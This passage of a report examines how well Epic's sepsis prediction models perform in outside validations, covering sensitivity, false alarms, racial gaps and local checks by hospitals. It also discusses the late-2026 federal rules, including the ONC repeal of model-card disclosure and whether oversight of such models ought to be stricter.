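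Sepsis has no such convenient replacement label. Phoenix is probably a better label than billing codes, but it depends on who got tested. Physician review of each record is better still, but it is slow and expensive, and reviewers can judge only what staff wrote down. Retraining on visits from after the alert went live adds another problem, because the alert will have changed who was tested and treated.

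Most hospitals also have too few cases to do this alone. An emergency department with 50,000 visits a year would see about 175 children who develop sepsis. If 30% of them were Black, the department would need almost seven years to collect the 350 cases among Black children required to detect a ten-point gap reliably. Epic might well have changed the model by then.

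## Who checks the model, and what the adult version's record shows

A single emergency department can't spend seven years finding out whether its sepsis alert works for Black children, so most of the checking falls to Epic, university researchers, large hospital systems and federal regulators. The history of Epic's adult sepsis model, a separate product on the market since 2018, shows how well such checks have worked.

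### The first adult version

Epic built the first adult version as a logistic regression, using more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They used the scores the model had calculated every 15 minutes for adults admitted to the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Patients counted as sepsis cases if they met either a federal surveillance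 definition or a combination of billing codes and clinical signs. The model's AUROC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64).

The researchers set the alert threshold at 6, within the range Epic recommended. The model alerted for 6,971 of 38,455 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). About 12% of the alerts were correct. By these counts, the model flagged 33% of hospitalizations with sepsis and 17% of those without it, so an alert only about doubled the odds of sepsis.

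Most of the 843 correct alerts were for patients whom doctors were already treating. Only 183 were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

In the University of Michigan announcement, Singh attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis and of when it starts, rather than to an error in Epic's own analysis. Wong and colleagues later wrote that the model's use of antibiotics as an input was another likely cause. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the order raises the score too late for a warning to help. Including those late scores makes a model look more accurate without helping patients.

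Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup without the tuning a hospital should do before launch. It also said their threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one.

The threshold argument is a weak defense, because a higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed even more cases, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The tuning argument is better, and Epic's second version relies on it. Epic also claimed the 183 patients as a success, because doctors might otherwise have missed them, while the researchers used them to show how little the model added. Both readings are fair, and a hospital has to decide whether finding 183 such patients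 is worth 6,971 alerts.

Tuttle and colleagues report that AUROCs in other tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites two studies that match the ends of that range, and their methods explain much of the difference. Kamran and colleagues got 0.47 when they used only scores from before treatment began. Cull and colleagues got 0.83 with a definition of sepsis based on diagnosis codes. The model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several health conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

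### Two county emergency departments

The 2024 paper *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* is closer to the pediatric model's setting, though its patients were adults. It covers 145,885 visits in 2023 to two emergency departments run by Harris Health, a public system in Houston. The alert was live and popped up when a doctor or nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6.

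Of 5,433 patients with sepsis, 2,253 had an alert at some point during the visit or any hospital stay that followed, a sensitivity of 41.5%. Half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun. When the researchers counted only alerts in the six hours before sepsis, the window Epic recommends, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%.

The 14.7% is uncertain because the paper gives two counts of patients with an alert in that window: 550 in its main results and 1,126 in its timing analysis. The larger count would give a sensitivity of about 26% by the same method. With either count, the alert was of little use as an early warning.

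The researchers suggest that racial differences between their patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black, and the people in Epic's original data probably hurt the model's performance. That is plausible, but they didn't report the model's accuracy separately for each group.

### The second adult version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient tree boosting, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at the four health systems described earlier. The second version was live at all four while the first ran silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

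The second version performed better everywhere, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. With each model's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the second version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first.

This time, Epic's own figures were also close to the outside results. The company had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. This agreement is probably the most important improvement, because a hospital that can trust the vendor's numbers has less to check for itself.

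| | First version, Michigan | First version, Houston | Second version, four systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 38,455 | 145,885 | 227,091 |
| AUROC | 0.63 | Not reported | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 41.5% at any time, 14.7% within six hours | Set at 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 31.4% at any time, 7.6% within six hours | 13% to 26% |
| Share of encounters with an alert | 18% | 4.9% | About 5% to 19% |

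The last entry in the table is calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity. At the University of Michigan, the first version flagged 18% of hospitalizations and caught a third of the sepsis cases. The second version would flag 19% and catch 60%. Part of that gain comes from differences in patients and case definitions, and from leaving out the nearly one third of Michigan's cases that began earliest.

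Differences between institutions remained large. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases. The model did better at the two health systems where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues think this is because infections that start outside the hospital are easier to predict than those that develop during a long stay.

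The alerts still burden staff. Many came right after patients arrived, when staff are busiest with those patients. Staff would need to handle 21 to 35 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. In a simulation, muting repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but didn't make the remaining ones much more accurate.

There is also little evidence that Epic's adult model helps patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites only one study suggesting a benefit. In that study, Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying from sepsis in the hospital were 44% lower after an alert based on the model's first version went live. But they compared periods before and after the launch and identified cases from billing codes, and more attention to sepsis may have added milder cases to the second period.

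Publishing the Michigan study's bad result may have helped push Epic to improve the model, but many hospitals didn't switch to the better version. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the newer version in August 2025. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan study and nearly three years after the replacement came out.

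### How a hospital can check a model

Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system, checked the second adult version before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the check, which is a good template for a children's hospital.

A hospital can test the model by running it silently. The team first matched the model's inputs to the names and formats in its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 earlier encounters. Then, from March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes without showing anyone the results. The final analysis covered 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals. A hospital that already has a live alert can still test a new version by running it silently behind the old one.

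A hospital should choose its main case definition before it sees any results, because picking a favorite afterward could make the model seem better than it is. The team used three definitions, each written so that software could apply it. Among the same patients, they found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, with AUROCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. The team also read 35 patient records to confirm that its software was finding the right data. For children, Phoenix is the obvious starting point, along with a count of how many lacked the relevant tests.

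Hospitals should measure the model at the threshold they intend to use. For the definition with 5,832 cases, a score of 9 gave the best statistical balance between sensitivity and specificity. At that threshold the model caught 82.4% of cases, but it flagged 21.2% of all encounters, and only 11.4% of those flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to decide whether they could respond to about one encounter in five. Scores run from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. No threshold gave a positive predictive value above 50%.

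The same step should cover timing. At a score of 9, the median warning came 3.4 hours before sepsis began under the definition. Using only scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures hardly changed the AUROC, but using only scores from before the first lactate test lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. Doctors often order lactate because they suspect sepsis, so the model was less accurate when they had the least evidence of it.

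The AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients, and Wong and colleagues also found no major racial gap beyond what differences in sepsis rates explained. These results are reassuring, but a model can have similar AUROCs for two groups and still have different sensitivities. A children's hospital should report the number of cases, the sensitivity and the false alarm rate for each group at the threshold it plans to use.

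**Hospitals should keep monitoring the model after launch.** The Mass General Brigham team calculated the AUROC every week and found no decline, although less than six months is a short time to look for one. The AUROC would also stay the same if a change in record-keeping lowered every patient's score equally, so a hospital should also track the number of alerts, the sepsis cases that triggered no alert, and the time between each alert and treatment.

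Monitoring is harder once the alerts are live, because they can increase the number of sepsis cases counted. Wong and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after each launch and found no significant change. A hospital can make the same comparison, and should repeat the silent test whenever Epic changes the model.

### What a check costs

Most of the cost of checking the model is staff time. A hospital needs someone who can extract data from its records, a statistician, and clinicians who can settle doubtful cases. Typical dollar costs are unconfirmed. In a hypothetical review of 300 records, two clinicians each spending 30 minutes on every record would need a total of 300 hours before anyone analyzed the results.

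Small hospitals also have too few sepsis cases to check the model well. Measuring a sensitivity of about one third to within ten percentage points takes about 85 children with sepsis, or roughly 24,000 visits at the PECARN rate. A community emergency department that sees 8,000 children a year would need three years. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals (a federal category for small rural hospitals) had only 19 to 102 adult sepsis cases between them, depending on the definition.

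Small, rural and independent hospitals are therefore the least able to run a check, along with general hospitals that treat relatively few children. Wong and colleagues say health systems commonly install such tools without testing them locally, citing a 2025 national survey by Paige Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs*. In that survey, 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to have done so.

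A small hospital can still learn something by reviewing its own sepsis cases. With 8,000 visits a year, it would expect about 28 children with sepsis, and a clinician might need a few days to read all 28 records and check whether and when the alert fired. This review would miss children whose sepsis nobody recognized, and it would give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. But it could show that the alert never fires in some rooms, or that it usually fires after antibiotics are started. Hospitals running the same version could also pool their results, and Epic is in the best position to organize that.

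### Federal rules in late 2026

Three sets of federal rules bear on a sepsis model, and one of them is about to get much weaker.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. A proprietary score that a nurse must act on quickly fits that condition poorly. The examples of devices in the FDA's 2022 guidance include software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts staff. In 2024 the FDA authorized Sepsis ImmunoScore, Prenosis's sepsis tool for adults.

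But guidance isn't binding, and the FDA issued a more permissive version in January 2026. It is unconfirmed how the agency now treats sepsis alerts built into record software, or whether Epic has sought authorization for its pediatric model. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the new federal rules, says many decision-support tools inside hospital records fall outside the FDA's device review.

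The second set of rules covers disclosure. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary for software makers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. More than 96% of US hospitals use certified software, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

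Since January 2025, makers of certified software that offers a predictive tool have had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, together often called a model card. *Nonalgorithmic* lists who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer tested it, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks. These rules presumably apply to Epic's pediatric model, so hospitals that use it should have been able to see much of what the public can't.

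ONC is repealing both duties. In December 2025 it proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revising seven, including the one on model cards, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the final rule removed only 14 criteria but kept the repeal of the model cards. The rule, known as HTI-5, appeared on October 28, 2026, and takes effect on December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The disclosure duty therefore still applies in early December, with about three weeks left.

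The third set comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. Under a 2024 regulation, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. This duty, which began in May 2025, applies whether or not the hospital built the tool.

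Epic's pediatric model almost certainly uses age, because normal vital signs depend on it, so the duty probably covers the model even if race isn't an input. A hospital that knows about the October 2026 findings would also struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a problem. But the regulation requires reasonable efforts and sets no minimum sensitivity for any group.

Section 1557's rule on these tools still seems to be in force. ONC assumed as much when it defended HTI-5 by saying that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. It is unconfirmed whether the department plans to change the rule or how actively it enforces it.

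ONC's argument leaves a gap when the FDA doesn't review a model. Only the nondiscrimination rule then remains, and it makes hospitals responsible for checking the model. To check it, they need to know the model's inputs, training data and performance by patient group. After December 28, federal certification will no longer require Epic to provide that information.

### Whether oversight should be stricter

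ONC justified the repeal by noting that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients and arguing that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the agency's proposal also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. The department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, but that includes many cuts unrelated to prediction models, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, broadly welcomed the final rule.

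A large majority of the public comments opposed the repeal. A nurse treating a feverish toddler won't read a model card, but some commenters pointed out that the main readers are the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety. A hospital can still demand the same information in its contract with the vendor, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large system can probably get it that way, but a small hospital has less bargaining power and may not have a lawyer who knows what to ask for.

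A better argument against relying on federal approval is that the model's performance varies between health systems. The second adult version's AUROC differed by 0.10 between them, and the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied even more, so an approval based on a few hospitals could give the rest false confidence. Slow approval could also discourage retraining, and retraining may be part of why the second version improved. Epic made that improvement without any known order from a regulator.

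The first version's history is still a reason for stricter rules. Hundreds of hospitals used it for years before a university team with the necessary data and expertise chose to test it, and many kept using it long after the results were public. If testing is left to volunteers, some early warning models will go untested, especially pediatric ones, because cases are rare and few hospitals have enough of them. Singh responded to the Michigan results by calling for more regulatory oversight and for open-source models that outsiders can easily test and hospitals can switch off if they aren't useful.

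Another federal program offers some evidence that official checks find problems. Medicare sent compliance demands to four of six vendors in the first three months of a pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance, according to Nonalgorithmic. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The incentives around insurance tools differ from those around a sepsis alert, but these errors came to light because somebody had to keep records of them.

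A narrower rule could require vendors to publish each model's sensitivity, false alarm rate and warning time at stated thresholds, using data from several hospitals, with separate results by age and race, and to update the figures when the model changes. This would avoid much of the burden of full approval. Hospitals would still need to do local checks, but smaller ones. A community hospital would need to confirm that its data reach the model and its alerts fire on time, instead of estimating from 28 children a year whether the model works.
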